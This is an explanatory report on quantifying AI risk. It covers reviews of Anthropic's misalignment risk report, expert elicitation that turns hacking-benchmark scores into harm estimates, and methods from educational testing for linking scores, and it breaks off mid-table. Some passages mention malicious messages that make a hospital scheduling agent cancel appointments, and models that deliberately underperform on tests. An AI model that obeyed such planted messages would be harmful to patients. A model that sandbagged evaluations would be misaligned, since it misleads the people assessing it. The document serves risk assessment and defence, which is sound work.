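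A review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows how much capability can matter. Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend) was low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this conclusion on several separate claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to do harm without anyone noticing), that severe misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if it occurred.

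Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

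Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. If the power to veto influenced the review, it probably made it less critical.

The review separates the quality of a company's practices from its level of risk. A model that can't carry out a catastrophic act poses little risk of one, whether the company's monitoring is excellent or poor. An assessor who looked only at the risk or only at the monitoring might credit the monitoring for the low risk or infer a high risk from weak monitoring. Anthropic had the highest grades in both of the company ratings described earlier, so even a leading grade among AI developers doesn't show that a company's practices keep its risk low.

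METR had drawn a similar distinction in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk of AI automating research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. It criticized a staff survey for its small sample and question wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because other evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do research and development in key fields.

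A risk that is low only because capabilities are limited can rise with the next model. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that catastrophic risk was low, this time for models as of July 15, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

### A mature hospital and an immature clinic

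A level 3 hospital with a drug-dosing agent can carry more risk than a level 1 clinic with a reminder program, even if the hospital catches a larger share of errors. In an invented example, the hospital's pharmacists and automatic limits catch 98% of the agent's dangerous errors. At the clinic, nobody is responsible for checking the program, and staff happen to notice 10% of its mistakes.

| Over one year | Hospital, level 3 | Clinic, level 1 |
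|---|---|---|
| Actions by the AI system | 100,000 dose changes | 20,000 reminders |
| Share with a relevant error | 0.1% | 1% |
| Errors | 100 | 200 |
| Errors that reach patients | 2 | 180 |
| Chance that such an error causes serious injury | 1 in 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected serious injuries | 0.5 | 0.018 |

The hospital has far better controls than the clinic, and only two errors reach its patients. Its expected number of injuries is still about 28 times the clinic's, because a wrong dose is much more dangerous than a wrong reminder.

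If the hospital's staff caught only 10% of the dosing errors, 90 would reach patients and cause an expected 22.5 serious injuries a year. The hospital's better controls cut that risk by a factor of 45. But in a survey of only these two organizations, higher maturity would go with higher risk. The same pattern could appear in a large survey if organizations with dangerous systems invest the most in managing them.

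With checking alone, the hospital would have to catch about 99.93% of the agent's dangerous errors to bring its expected injuries down to the clinic's level. It could reach that level more easily by restricting the agent to drugs that rarely do serious harm at the wrong dose.

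## How can a test score be turned into an estimate of harm?

The comparison of the hospital and the clinic was a small risk model. It split a harm into steps, put a number on each step and multiplied the numbers. Engineers have long assessed nuclear power plants and spacecraft this way. For an AI system, a test score can be one of the numbers.

For deliberate misuse, the basic formula is:

Expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

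An attempt usually has to get through several steps to succeed, so modelers split the probability further. The hospital could model malicious cancellations like this, taking 7% from its test with 200 planted messages and inventing the other values:

| Step | Value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers per year | 10 | 10 attackers |
| Malicious messages per attacker | 30 | 300 messages |
| Chance that a message makes the agent cancel an appointment | 7% | 21 cancellations |
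| Chance that the appointment is urgent | 10% | 2.1 urgent cancellations |
| Chance that staff don't notice in time | 50% | 1.05 missed appointments |
| Average harm per missed appointment | $20,000 | $21,000 a year |

The $21,000 is a long-run average. If missed appointments happened independently of one another, about a third of years would have none.

The test supplies only the third row. If the supplier updates the agent and its success rate in the same test doubles to 14%, expected harm also doubles, to $42,000, provided nothing else changes. But if the hospital also installs software that holds every urgent cancellation until a human confirms it, and staff then miss only 5% of the malicious ones, expected harm falls to $4,200, a fifth of what it was before the update. Risk can also rise without any change in the test result. If the success rate stays at 7% but the number of attackers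 grows from 10 to 100, expected harm grows tenfold.

Some attacks can succeed by more than one route. MATRA counts only the easiest route, but a risk model can combine the chances of success for all of them.

### From hacking puzzles to probabilities

The hospital's 7% fits its row well because the hospital tested its own agent with the kind of message it fears. Most benchmarks test something much less similar to the harm being estimated. If a model solves 55% of a set of hacking puzzles, someone still has to judge how likely a criminal using it is to succeed in a real attack, because the score doesn't give that probability directly.

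*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tried this with Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Cybench roughly measures each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers described a criminal group that attacks a large US company, and split the scenario into six steps: the number of such groups, their attempts per year, gaining access, creating and deploying malware, achieving their aims, and the damage. They studied only the malware step. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated that a group without AI would succeed at this step 25% of the time.

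The researchers invited 20 specialists from think tanks, universities, research labs and government. Nine took part in a two-hour online workshop, split into two groups. Two left after the first hour, and the researchers excluded the answers of two others who had misunderstood the question. That left five people's answers for the three hardest puzzles.

The participants looked at five puzzles in order of difficulty. For each one, they estimated how likely the criminals were to succeed with an AI model that could solve that puzzle but none of the harder ones. They followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), in which each person first answers alone, then compares reasons with the others, then gives a revised answer. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and participants don't have to agree. The organizers then combine the revised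 answers mathematically.

The published answers give these results, with simple averages in the last column:

| Fastest human team's time on the hardest solvable puzzle | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% | 58% |

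Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to 40–65%.

The averages don't show how much the two groups disagreed. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that the puzzles were too tidy to reveal much about real malware development, where many problems interact, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. On the hardest puzzle, every estimate in one group differed by more than 30 percentage points from every estimate in the other. If everyone had been in group A, the study would have reported about 72% with little apparent disagreement.

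With every other step unchanged, group A's answers would multiply the scenario's expected harm by about 2.9, and group B's by about 1.5. The researchers point out that more puzzles wouldn't resolve this difference, because the groups disagreed about what puzzles prove. They recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a realistic task with and without AI.

They also list weaknesses in their own procedure. Participants had only 15 minutes per puzzle, and some felt pressure to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles kept getting harder. The question was vague enough that participants asked how well the company was defended, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. Some puzzles may also have taken human teams a long time because the work was tedious rather than difficult.

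### A model of the whole scenario

The same research group extended the approach from one step to a complete scenario in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). They first choose scenarios and break them into factors. They then use incident records and expert review to estimate the baseline, which is the risk if attackers get no useful help from AI. To test the review, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one reviewer.

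Next, they choose an indicator for each factor, usually a benchmark. It should be relevant to the factor and accepted by other researchers, and the best models should still score well below the maximum. They prefer tasks they can rank by difficulty, so that each factor has about five capability levels, each represented by a harder task than the one before. Their definition of a level is stricter than the one in the Cybench workshop. A model is at a given level if it solves that level's task more than nine times in ten and usually fails at anything harder.

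Experts then estimate every factor at every level, in two rounds under the IDEA protocol. Each time, they give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the two extremes. Letting experts state their own confidence is supposed to reduce the common habit of giving ranges that are too narrow. Ten factors at five levels require 50 sets of estimates from each expert, and one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work. To save effort, the researchers don't ask about probabilities that are already at least 85% without AI.

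The last step works out how uncertain the total is. The researchers fit a curve to each expert's numbers for each factor, so that values near the best guess are more likely than the extremes. A computer program selects one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's curves and calculates the total. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the totals shows the uncertainty. Each total uses only one expert's curves, so a pessimist's estimates aren't mixed with an optimist's.

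A best guess alone can mislead when the range is lopsided. For quantities such as costs, the methodology uses a curve whose average is (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6. Suppose an expert at the hospital is certain that a missed appointment costs between $5,000 and $200,000, with a best guess of $20,000. The average is $47,500, more than twice the best guess, because a few very expensive cases raise it.

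The result might be a claim such as 90% confidence that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year. The 90% reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average and doesn't account for how much damage varies from year to year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risks in which rare, extreme events cause much of the damage, and they recommend modeling those separately.

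### Nine cyber scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the methodology to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a state. It uses two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, the second of which is based on 40 real software flaws. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who accepted made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The researchers also prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts and make estimates for all nine scenarios. A human expert checked the model's answers for implausible values.

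In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher when attackers had the best AI of October 2025 than when they had no AI. It was higher still with a model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. In some scenarios AI mainly attracted more attackers, and in others it made attacks more successful or more damaging.

On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the factors compounded these gaps, and the humans' estimate of the total increase could be more than ten times as large. The results for the other eight scenarios come from the same method, and the researchers could not compare those with human estimates.

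In the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI of the time might hinder skilled attackers. But part of the reduction probably comes from the arithmetic, because they often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. For the hospital's missed appointments, the baseline had a best guess of $20,000 and an average of $47,500. If a simulated expert raises the best guess to $25,000 but gives a range of only $15,000 to $40,000, the average falls to about $25,800, a large decrease even though the expert meant to report an increase.

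Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that other experts can say which ones they dispute, which is hard to do with a label like "moderate".

### Bands in place of precise numbers

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* takes a broader approach. It covers societal harms of every kind, trading precision about each one for a lower chance of missing some. Assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, access to tools and surroundings, and the areas of life it could damage. For each, they write step-by-step pathways from the system to a harm, working either forward from a capability or backward from a disaster.

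Assessors then choose a likelihood band and a severity level. Most likelihood bands cover a tenfold range. The highest runs from 1 in 10 to certainty, the next from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and so on. The lowest of the six severity levels starts at one death or $10 million in damage, and the highest starts at 500 million deaths or $400 trillion. The hospital's $21,000 a year would fall below the lowest level unless a missed appointment caused a death.

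The framework aims to combine evidence from different methods into absolute estimates of how large a risk is, not just how it ranks. For example, suppose one step in a pathway to harm is getting past a safety filter, and testers succeeded in 30% of attempts. Assessors treat the 30% as partial evidence of how likely that step is. They consider how closely the test resembled real use and document their reasons for keeping or changing the figure. They can use benchmark results and arguments from safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) as evidence for other steps.

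Unlike the maturity levels and threat grades in earlier sections, these bands have numerical limits, so a reader can check them against events. Much of that advantage disappears when the workbook converts each pair of bands into a single risk level from 0 to 9, which is much less informative than the original pair. Level 5, for example, includes both a 1% chance of an event that kills 20 people (0.2 expected deaths) and a 1 in 100,000 chance of an event that kills almost 500 million (nearly 5,000 expected deaths).

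Two teams could also get different results from the same opinions. When assessors still disagree after discussion, this framework uses the highest well-supported estimate, to avoid understating the risk. The cyber models give every expert's view the same weight. If five experts at the hospital put a probability at 1%, 1%, 2%, 2% and 10%, the framework would use 10%, provided that estimate is well supported, while equal weighting would give an average of 3.2%.

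The framework's "assessment maturity levels" describe the depth of the analysis, not the maturity of an organization, so a hospital with no AI policy could still commission the deepest assessment. The simplest protocols cover broad groups of characteristics, while the deepest examine individual characteristics, how they interact, and how harm spreads through society.

### Where a maturity assessment could enter

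A risk model can use evidence about an organization's practices at the steps where a control should stop the harm. In the hospital's model, an auditor who has examined how staff review cancellations can help estimate the chance that they don't notice a malicious one in time.

The right input to the model is the auditor's finding about one control, rather than the maturity level. The level averages or summarizes practices that have nothing to do with this step, such as training and purchasing. A rule that staff miss 50% of malicious cancellations at level 1, 20% at level 2 and 5% at level 3 would also rest on invented figures.

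Even that finding needs to be based on a measurement. The hospital could plant 60 fake malicious cancellations over several months without warning staff. If staff missed 12, the miss rate would be 20%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 32%. Replacing the model's invented 50% with 20% would lower the estimate of expected harm from $21,000 to $8,400, with a range of roughly $5,000 to $13,400. The estimate would still depend on the fakes resembling real attacks and on staff behaving the same way on nights and weekends.

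To justify a general rule for level 2, researchers would need such tests from many organizations at each level, with similar systems and the same control. They would also need to show that organizations at the same level have similar miss rates. If some level 2 hospitals miss 5% and others 60%, the average would be of little use for estimating this hospital's miss rate.

Other audit findings can help a modeler decide how much to trust a number. Complete logs make an incident count more believable. If the hospital repeats the test every quarter, the 20% is less likely to be out of date. But the modeler has to avoid counting the same control twice. If the original test of 200 messages had included the receptionist's check, the 7% would already reflect it, and multiplying by the miss rate would make the risk look too low.

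### Where the estimates can go wrong

Experts may be too sure of themselves. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as they should if they believed their colleagues were equally well informed. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38. One expert gave a value three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently having overlooked it. The correlation measures consistency rather than accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong. Organizers can test accuracy more directly by asking the same experts questions with known answers and counting how often the correct answer falls within their ranges.

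The steps may also depend on one another. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of three steps 80% of the time, while the rest succeed 20% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 12.5%. The actual chance of completing all three steps is 26%, because the attackers who get past the first step are mostly the skilled ones. To account for this, the methodology has experts estimate the chance of success at each step given success at the one before. The correct estimates here are 50%, 68% and 76%, which multiply to 26%, but people don't find such estimates easy to make. The cyber models also don't directly link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although easier attacks should attract more people.

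If testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperforms, every factor that relies on the test will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would be the largest source of uncertainty in their risk models if they included it.

Benchmarks can also become too easy to distinguish between models. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench tasks in 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of them in 2025. Once two models can both solve the hardest task, they get the same risk estimate, even if their abilities are very different. A benchmark may also not test the skill that a scenario depends on. Amateur phishing showed the largest increase with the AI of October 2025, which the simulated experts attributed to AI's skill at writing personalized emails. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests that skill, so the estimate for this scenario comes mostly from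 the estimator's general knowledge.

The estimate also leaves out scenarios that nobody modeled. The cyber researchers modeled nine of the 560 combinations of attacker, target and method that their lists allowed. They preferred kinds of attack that had happened before, which gave them better data but excluded possibilities such as an AI agent attacking on its own initiative. They argue that new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over 12 months. Even if they are right, the sum of the nine scenarios isn't the total risk from AI-assisted hacking, and a low sum doesn't prove safety.

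The hardest problem is checking the estimates. Attackers don't publish their failures, and victims often don't report attacks. If real losses rise, it is hard to tell how much AI contributed, because models and attackers' habits change at the same time. For very rare disasters, there may be no cases to count. Murray and colleagues propose registering predictions before uplift studies and comparing them with the studies' results. They also expect companies that track attacks to see some effects. One of their models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per attacker once AI can solve all of BountyBench.

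Ordinary organizations can check the early steps of an estimate long before they can check the last one. The hospital's model predicts 300 malicious messages and 21 malicious cancellations a year. If the logs show 30 such cancellations after three months, the model is wrong, and the hospital can correct it before a patient misses treatment.

### The numbers already inside a threshold

These weaknesses might lead a manager to avoid numerical estimates, as AI developers mostly do. Their safety frameworks instead require extra safeguards when a model crosses a capability threshold. Murray and colleagues object that without measuring the risk itself, nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough.

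The proponents also argue that a company that releases a model just below a threshold has decided that the remaining risk is acceptable, which implies some probability and amount of harm even if nobody has written them down. Likewise, a hospital rule that flaws scored 7.0 or higher need urgent repair implies that a 6.9 can wait. Aviation regulators put the acceptable risk in writing as a number. In the US, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours. None of the twelve AI companies that SaferAI graded had stated a risk tolerance fully in numbers.

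This is a good argument for writing the estimate down so that others can challenge it. Writing it down doesn't make it accurate, though, and people can trust a figure from five experts who split into two groups more than they would ever trust the statement "we think this is fine". The aviation limit works partly because the industry has long records of component failures and crashes, while AI developers have much less evidence to use.

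How accurate the hospital's estimate must be depends on the decision. Suppose its managers can defend any figure between $5,000 and $100,000 a year for the harm from malicious cancellations, and software that holds urgent cancellations would prevent 90% of it. If the software costs $2,000 a year, it is worth buying at every figure in the range. If it costs $30,000, the answer depends on the true figure, and the managers should find out which row of the model contributes most to the spread before buying it.

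## What must a conversion show before results are comparable?

A hospital board that receives a maturity level, a threat ranking and a flaw score may want all three on one scale. Standards bodies and consultants publish many tables that seem to help, usually under the name "mapping". People use that word for three different things:

- A crosswalk matches the requirements or categories of one framework to those of another. For example, it might pair a rule about keeping logs with another framework's rule about records.
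- A chosen conversion rule turns one result into another because its designers decided that it should. The AIVSS bands, which turn 7.1 into "high", are a rule of this kind.
- A link is a relation between two scales that researchers estimate, usually by assessing the same cases with both methods, or sometimes from structured expert judgement.

OWASP released version 0.8 of AIVSS, which contains the scoring formula and its bands, with a separate crosswalk to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. A developer can use a crosswalk like this to find requirements that bear on a risk such as tool misuse, but can't use it to determine what AIVSS score an agent would get after meeting them.

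### Matching clauses without matching levels

*UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) gives an unusually explicit mapping of three documents to a shared set of controls for AI in transport, such as traffic signals and driver assistance. It splits the documents into 154 obligations: 55 from ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, 37 from the EU's AI Act and 62 from NIST's framework. It then merges these into 12 controls, such as "data quality assurance" and "incident response". By the paper's count, a company could cover all three documents with 20 records instead of 37.

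They used three tests to decide how to treat each pair of obligations:

- **Intent:** do both obligations require the same action on the same object? Checking that a dataset is complete and checking it for unfair bias are different actions, so these became separate controls.
- **Evidence:** would one record satisfy an assessor who asked about either obligation? If not, the merged control needs two records.
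- **Strictness:** does everyone who meets one obligation also meet the other?

The strictness test shows that two requirements matched in a crosswalk are not necessarily equivalent. Butt and colleagues call strictness "a partial order and not a ranking", which means that for some pairs of requirements, neither is stricter. They judged that the AI Act's rules on data are more detailed than ISO's, so a company that meets the Act's rules also meets ISO's, but not necessarily the reverse. For human oversight, neither document is stricter. The Act specifies how people must be able to intervene, while ISO calls for documented management of oversight, and a company could do either without the other.

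Grades are also hard to convert. Suppose one auditor puts a company's data practices at level 2 of 3 under a model based on ISO's standard, and another puts them at level 2 of 5 under a model based on NIST's. The crosswalk shows that both auditors looked at data quality, but it doesn't show where the middle of a three-level scale falls on a five-level one, because Butt and colleagues compared requirements but not grades.

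Butt and colleagues checked their work with software that followed every link between an obligation, a control and a record, and found none broken. This shows that the links are complete, but not that they are correct. They state that ISO's annex has nine areas of controls, but their catalogue cites twelve area numbers from it, so some references are probably wrong. A second person who independently matched a sample of clauses might have noticed the discrepancy. They plan such a test of inter-rater agreement, and they state that their results don't establish that a company is ready to comply.

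### How testing specialists link scores

Educational testing has dealt with conversions for about a century. During the First World War, the US Army used several versions of an intelligence test to prevent cheating, so its psychologists had to check that no version was easier than the others. *Linking Educational Assessments* (Mislevy, 1992) and *Linking Results of Distinct Assessments* (Linn, 1993) classify conversion methods by what each requires and which comparisons it supports. Mislevy also warned that statistics cannot make all tests comparable.

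The National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999) explains four kinds of link. The last column gives an invented counterpart for AI:

| Link | When it applies | What users can do with it | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equating | Two versions of one test follow the same specification and are about equally difficult and reliable | Treat the scores as interchangeable | Two sets of 200 malicious messages, drawn from one pool by the same rules |
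| Calibration | Two tests cover the same subject but differ in length or difficulty | Compare scores, allowing for different margins of error | A quick check with 50 messages and a full test with 1,000 |
| Projection | The same people take both tests, which may measure different things | Predict one score from the other, in one direction | Predicting how often attacks on an agent succeed from its AIVSS score |
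| Moderation | Different groups take different tests | Make very general comparisons | Treating the top tenth of one firm's ratings as equal to the top tenth of another's |

Moderation can be statistical (matching the distributions of scores) or social (having judges decide which results correspond). Linn counts these as separate types, for a total of five.

Equating has the strictest requirements. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, lists six. The two tests must measure the same construct, under the same conditions, with equally high reliability. Symmetry means converting a score to the other scale and back returns the original score. Invariance means the conversion is the same whichever group researchers use to estimate it. Equity means a test taker has no reason to prefer one test to the other. Moses describes these requirements as aspirations that real tests rarely meet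 perfectly.

Equity fails when one test is less reliable than the other, even if both give the same result on average. The National Research Council repeats an old piece of testing lore that someone who expects to do badly should choose the less reliable test, because it offers a better chance of a lucky score. Suppose malicious messages succeed against an AI supplier's agent 7% of the time, and a hospital buys only agents with a measured rate below 5%. The supplier has about a 10% chance of passing a test with 200 messages, but less than a 1% chance of passing one with 1,000. If the hospital accepts either test, a supplier with a weak product is better off choosing the shorter one.

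### A correlation of 0.6

Two straight-line formulas are common, and they give different answers. Each starts with how far a score lies above or below the average, in standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). If *X* is the first score and *Y* the second, the formulas are:

Alignment: *Y* = mean of *Y* + (SD of *Y* ÷ SD of *X*) × (*X* − mean of *X*)

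Prediction: *Y* = mean of *Y* + correlation × (SD of *Y* ÷ SD of *X*) × (*X* − mean of *X*)

Alignment keeps a score the same number of standard deviations from the average. Prediction moves it closer to the average, because an extreme result on one method partly reflects luck, or features that the other method doesn't measure.

Suppose researchers score 200 AI agents by two methods, and the scores have a correlation of 0.6. The first method's scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The second method's average 5.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. One agent gets 70 on the first method, which is 2 standard deviations above average:

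- Alignment puts the agent 2 standard deviations above average on the second scale, at 8.0.
- Prediction puts it 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 standard deviations above average, at 6.8.
- Predicting back from 6.8 gives 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 standard deviations above average on the first scale, or 57.2 instead of the original 70.

If the second scale used the same bands as CVSS, 8.0 would be "high" and 6.8 "medium". Alignment is the right way to give two scales the same spread, and it is symmetric. Prediction is better for estimating what this agent would have scored, but it can't make the two scores interchangeable because it isn't symmetric.

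Even the better guess is imprecise. Its typical error is √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 of the second scale's standard deviation, so knowing the first score reduces it by only 20%. Here the typical error is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 points. If errors follow a bell curve, about 95% of agents with a 70 on the first scale would score between 4.4 and 9.2 on the second, a range that includes "medium", "high" and "critical".

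Alignment predicts slightly less accurately. At a correlation of 0.6, its typical error is √(2 × (1 − 0.6)), or 0.89 of a standard deviation. At correlations below 0.5, an aligned score has a larger error than giving every agent the average score. To reduce the error to half a standard deviation, researchers need a correlation of 0.866 for prediction or 0.875 for alignment. Moses reports that the testing specialist Neil Dorans argued against publishing an alignment table for two tests with a correlation below 0.866.

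These formulas use means and standard deviations, so they treat both scales as interval scales. Researchers with ordinal scores can match percentiles instead. A score higher than 98% of agents' scores on one method then corresponds to the score at the same percentile on the other, and renumbering either scale without changing its order doesn't change the matches. But percentile matching can be applied to any two sets of scores, even unrelated ones such as hospitals' maturity levels and their cafeteria ratings, so a conversion table alone doesn't show that two methods measure the same thing.

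### One scale for American school tests

The most thorough public examination of such a proposal came from the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. In 1997, President Clinton proposed voluntary national tests in reading and mathematics, and some opponents suggested linking existing state and commercial tests instead. Congress asked the council whether one scale could connect those tests to each other and to the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey of what students know.

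In *Uncommon Measures* (1999), the council's committee concluded that it was not feasible to put the full array of tests on a single scale or to report individual students' scores on the NAEP scale. The tests differed in content, format, margin of error, use, and consequences for students or schools that did badly. Linking a smaller number of tests would help only if they were very similar. The committee pointed out that a formula could link a reading test to a mathematics test, but nobody could say what the converted score meant.

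In the early 1970s, the Anchor Test Study linked eight reading tests with reasonable accuracy, using 21 groups of about 5,000 students who each took two tests. The relationships between scores were similar for boys and girls but differed between racial groups. The results were obsolete by the time they came out, mainly because the tests had changed.

McLaughlin (1998) later linked mathematics tests in four states to NAEP. The 95% interval for a student's converted score was almost two standard deviations wide, so the scores were too imprecise to report for individuals. Students with the same state score also had different predicted NAEP scores depending on their school district and whether they belonged to a minority.

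Incentives can make a conversion table out of date. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the state tests than on NAEP. The National Research Council explains that when a state attaches rewards or penalties to its own test, teaching shifts toward what that test covers. A conversion table made before that shift would then overstate students' NAEP performance. An AI developer that trains its models to pass one safety test could make a conversion table misleading in the same way.

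Links worked better for large groups. When Virginia changed test suppliers, researchers gave 596 students both the old and new eighth-grade mathematics tests and found a correlation of 0.81. Predictions from the old tests closely matched the next year's statewide results but varied substantially for individual districts. A link can therefore be precise enough to compare averages but not to convert the score of an individual student or AI agent.

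Averages don't solve every problem, however. Reardon and colleagues (2021) put school districts' average scores from different state tests on the NAEP scale. Moses and Dorans replied with evidence that links between district averages can differ from state to state even when the correlation is 0.98 or higher. A high correlation within each state means that two tests order its districts in nearly the same way, but a given score on one test may still correspond to different scores on the other in different states.

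### Eight tests for AI methods

Anyone who proposes to convert AI risk results could reasonably have to pass eight tests, adapted from those used in education:

| Test | What the designers should show |
|---|---|
| Same case | Both methods assessed the same system, in the same version, with the same scope and at the same time |
| Common construct | Both methods are meant to measure one named property |
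| Rater reliability | Different assessors get similar results with each method |
| Shared sample | Enough cases have results from both methods |
| Stated error | Every converted result comes with a range |
| Stability | The conversion is about the same in different sectors and for different types of system |
| New cases | The conversion works on cases that the designers didn't use to create it |
| Renewal | Someone repeats the study when either method changes |

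The same-case test excludes some comparisons that appear to pass it. Suppose one firm tests a language model in May, and another tests the hospital's scheduling agent in September. If attacks succeed less often in September, the cause could be the agent's message filter or a model update rather than a difference in how the firms test.

"AI risk" is too vague to serve as the common construct, because a method that grades policies and one that counts successful attacks could both be described as measuring it. "The chance that one malicious message makes the agent cancel an appointment" is specific enough for someone to check whether both methods measure it.

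Even if two methods measure exactly the same property, their reliability limits how strongly their results can correlate. The highest correlation to expect is √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second). With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, this is 0.69. An observed correlation of 0.6 would then suggest that the underlying properties correlate at about 0.6 ÷ 0.69 = 0.87, and that much of the disagreement comes from the assessors. Better rubrics might then make the conversion usable. If both reliabilities were already near 1, a correlation of 0.6 would mean that the methods measure substantially different things, and better rubrics wouldn't help. The agreement statistics described earlier can show which assessors disagree, but this calculation requires a reliability estimate for each method.

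The shared sample has to be larger than the samples in many AI studies. With a correlation of 0.6 among 25 systems, the 95% interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.80, so the link could be nearly useless or fairly good. With 200 systems, the interval narrows to about 0.50 to 0.68. The sample also has to include the kinds of system users will want to convert. A study of 200 customer service chatbots is weak evidence about agents that change drug doses.

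How much error is acceptable depends on the decision, so designers should set a target before they collect data. One example from the National Research Council is to place at least 95% of students on the correct side of a threshold. Suppose the hospital wants 95% confidence that a converted score is on the correct side of 7.0. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, the predicted score would have to be below about 5.0 or above about 9.0. About half of the agents would have predictions below 5.0, and the hospital could clear them without using the second method. But a prediction of 9.0 would require a score of about 94 on the first method, which is more than four standard deviations above average, so the conversion could almost never confirm that an agent needs urgent repair.

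### A link that is wrong for every agent

Stability needs its own check, because an average link can conceal large errors for each group. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, introduced two measures of how much a link differs between groups. One applies to a particular score, and the other summarizes the differences across all scores. For a score *x*, the calculation is:

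RMSD(*x*) = √(sum over groups of [group's share × (group's converted score − overall converted score)²]) ÷ SD of the second scale

Suppose 70% of the systems in a study are chatbots and 30% are agents. For a score of 60 on the first method, the overall link gives 6.0 on the second. A link based only on the chatbots gives 5.4, and one based only on the agents gives 7.4, so they differ from the overall link by 0.6 and 1.4. Squaring these differences and weighting them by each group's share gives 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.252 and 0.3 × 1.96 = 0.588, which add up to 0.84. The square root is 0.92, and dividing by a standard deviation of 1.5 gives 0.61.

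A user who applied the overall link would understate an agent's score by 1.4 points on average and give it a "medium" instead of a "high". Collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the error comes from combining two groups that need different conversions. The designers would have to publish separate tables or limit the conversion to one type of system.

The best conversion is likely to differ between groups when two methods weight the same components differently. For example, researchers linked a total score from the SAT to one from the ACT, both US college admission tests. Mathematics made up half of that SAT total but only a quarter of the ACT total, and the best conversion differed between men and women. Unlike CVSS, AIVSS takes an agent's autonomy and tools into account, so a conversion between them based on flaws in simple chatbots would probably fail for agents that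 act on their own.

Moses warns that some of the most serious problems arise when people estimate a link in a special study and then apply it to other groups or conditions. Designers of an AI conversion can check for this problem by leaving a sector, such as health care, out of the data they use to build the conversion. If the errors are much larger for hospitals than for the sectors they used, they shouldn't offer the conversion to hospitals.

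Renewing a conversion matters more for AI than for school tests, because suppliers can update a model in the middle of a study. Errors also accumulate when designers convert through a series of versions. If three conversions each add an independent error of 0.5 points, the total error is 0.5 × √3, or about 0.87 points. Testing programs reduce this problem by linking a new version directly to several old ones. A scoring organization could do the same by archiving a set of systems and rescoring them with each new version of its method.

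### Which of the hospital's results can pass

Every possible conversion among the hospital's maturity level, threat ranking and flaw score fails the same-case test:

| Pair | Why it fails |
|---|---|
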